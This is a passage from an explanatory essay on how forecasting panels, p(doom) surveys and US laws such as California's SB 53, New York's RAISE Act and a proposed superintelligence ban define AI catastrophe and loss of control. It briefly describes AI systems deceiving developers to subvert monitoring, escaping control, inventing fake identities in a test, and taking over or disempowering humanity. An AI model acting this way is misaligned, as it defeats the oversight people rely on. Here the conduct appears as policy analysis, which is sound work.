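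The two groups therefore agreed more about whether AI would eventually do severe harm than about whether it would cause an existential catastrophe this century. But the two questions differed in both date and outcome, so it is unclear which difference explains the closer agreement. Self-reported well-being covers some bad futures in which nobody dies, but the eight billion comfortable people would presumably report doing well.

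### Newer expert panels

The tournament's organisers now run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. It uses the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe and gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

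The median expert gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, or 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Some forecasters gave lower numbers because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act before anything killed 800 million people.

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. The experts' forecasts for 2050 therefore ranged from 1% to 62%, depending on the size of the disaster and the speed of AI progress, and a newspaper could describe any of them as the chance of an AI disaster.

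One of the panel's questions did concern power. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two more will join them by 2040. Forecasters can therefore put numbers on some questions about control, but the index measures how humans govern each other. If AI systems wrote every law and a freely elected parliament approved them all, a country's score might hardly change.

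*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports much higher probabilities over a shorter period. A panel of 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud to weapons. For 18 of them, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if companies and governments carried on as they were. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 0.08% to 1% for the same date.

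Most of that gap probably comes from the word "catastrophic". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, says it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Only the clause about intangible harm might cover a peaceful takeover, but it has no numerical threshold, so each expert had to decide how much harm was enough.

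### What people mean by "p(doom)"

AI researchers often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will lead to disaster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Wikipedia's definition of p(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" from AI, but it introduces Wikipedia's list of estimates as the risk of human extinction from losing control of a superintelligence. The people on the list may not have had extinction or loss of control specifically in mind.

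*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, but lists eight people's figures side by side. For Christiano it gives 46%, his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, rather than 20%, his probability that most humans would die. The same passage presents the AI researchers' mean of 14.4% as a risk of extinction, although the question they answered also included disempowerment.

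Two other entries are 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both men. Bengio's figure was for AI that "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei's was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase mentions extinction. A collapse from which people recovered after two centuries would fit Amodei's words but would not be an existential catastrophe.

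Different definitions of "doom" could lead people to argue even when they agree about the risks. Two colleagues might both think there is a 4% chance that AI kills everyone and a 12% chance that it takes over permanently but leaves people alive. If one uses "doom" to mean extinction and the other uses it for any permanent loss of power, the first will report 4% and the second 16%. Another pair might both say 10% but agree about very little, because one expects a deadly virus and the other expects people to hand over power peacefully.

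The figures can also differ in the period they cover and in whether they are conditional on somebody building superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI, as 10–20%, but *The three main doctrines* gives it as 50%. Without the original questions and dates, a reader can't tell whether Hinton changed his mind or was estimating something different.

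Definitions can't explain all the disagreement. Roman Yampolskiy's figure on the same list is 99.9%, and no choice of wording would reconcile that with estimates close to zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. This lack of exposure may affect both how likely they think a disaster is and how they interpret the question.

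### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

Lawmakers have set their thresholds far lower than most forecasters. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced "frontier" AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). An analysis for the California Assembly specifies that the harm must come from a single incident. Another Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people.

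The law covers only certain kinds of incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists those in which a model helps make or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The definition excludes harm from publicly accessible information and from lawful activity by the federal government.

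SB 53 therefore treats evading control as a possible cause of harm, not as a harm in itself. A model that escaped onto thousands of computers would not reach the threshold if it hurt nobody and did little damage. A takeover might reach it without any deaths, because the Assembly's analysis includes loss of property as well as damage to it. AI systems that seized the world's factories would take more than $1 billion of property, but systems that bought the factories at a fair price would not reach the threshold. Gradual disempowerment would probably fall outside the definition too, because it isn't a single incident.

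New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", for which the threshold is much lower. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* includes among them any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, so one injured person is enough. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. This is the closest either law comes to a threshold for control, because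 nobody has to be harmed, although the deception must still make deaths, injuries or property damage more likely.

### A bill that forbids an ability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026. It has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no number of deaths or dollars. A system qualifies if it can either match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

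The bill treats human disempowerment as a danger in its own right, unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would ban a system that could disempower humanity even if the system never tried to. But it might allow many specialised systems that together left people with no say, if none was capable enough to count as superintelligence.

A regulator would find the ban hard to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try. The bill would therefore also ban systems that show "precursor" traits, which are easier to test for. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

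This makes the ban very broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that any one of six such traits would make a system illegal, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that current models can automate research and hack into computers. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it would outlaw the leading ones if the sponsors' description of them is accurate. The agents that invented fake identities in AISI's test would also seem to meet the condition about deceiving humans.

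### Fifty people and eight billion

SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths, which a single airliner crash can meet. Killing everyone on Earth would mean about 160 million times as many deaths. Using the word "catastrophic" for both may make extinction seem no worse than an industrial accident, or give readers the impression that the law is about extinction.

There is a good case for a low threshold for deaths. Extinction would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths, so a developer who has to assess catastrophic risk under that law can't leave it out. A low threshold also lets officials act on a failure while there is still time to learn from it. But even a threshold of one death would miss a takeover in which people survive and keep their property.

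The thresholds also differ in how they weigh money against lives. SB 53 uses $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, which works out to $20 million per person. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses $100 billion or 50 deaths ($2 billion per death), and Noetel's uses $100 billion or a million deaths ($100,000 per death). Nobody chose these ratios to put a price on a life, but they affect which events count. An AI cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone would meet only SB 53's threshold. An AI-designed virus that killed 10,000 people and did little economic damage would meet the first two thresholds but not Noetel's.

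The table lists the thresholds in rough order of size. The last two rows have no number and are placed at the end because they concern humanity as a whole.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Harm or control |
|---|---|---|
| One death or injury after loss of control of a frontier model | RAISE Act, reportable incidents | Both |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | SB 53 and RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | Harm |
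| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Harm |
| More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms | Noetel | Harm, and possibly control |
| More than $1 trillion of damage from unintended power-seeking | Carlsmith's fourth premise | Harm, with power-seeking as the cause |
| More than 10% of people dead within five years | 2022 tournament and 2026 panel | Harm |
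| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 tournament | Harm |
| Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Grace and colleagues | Either |
| An AI system able to disempower humanity | Sanders and Casar | Control |
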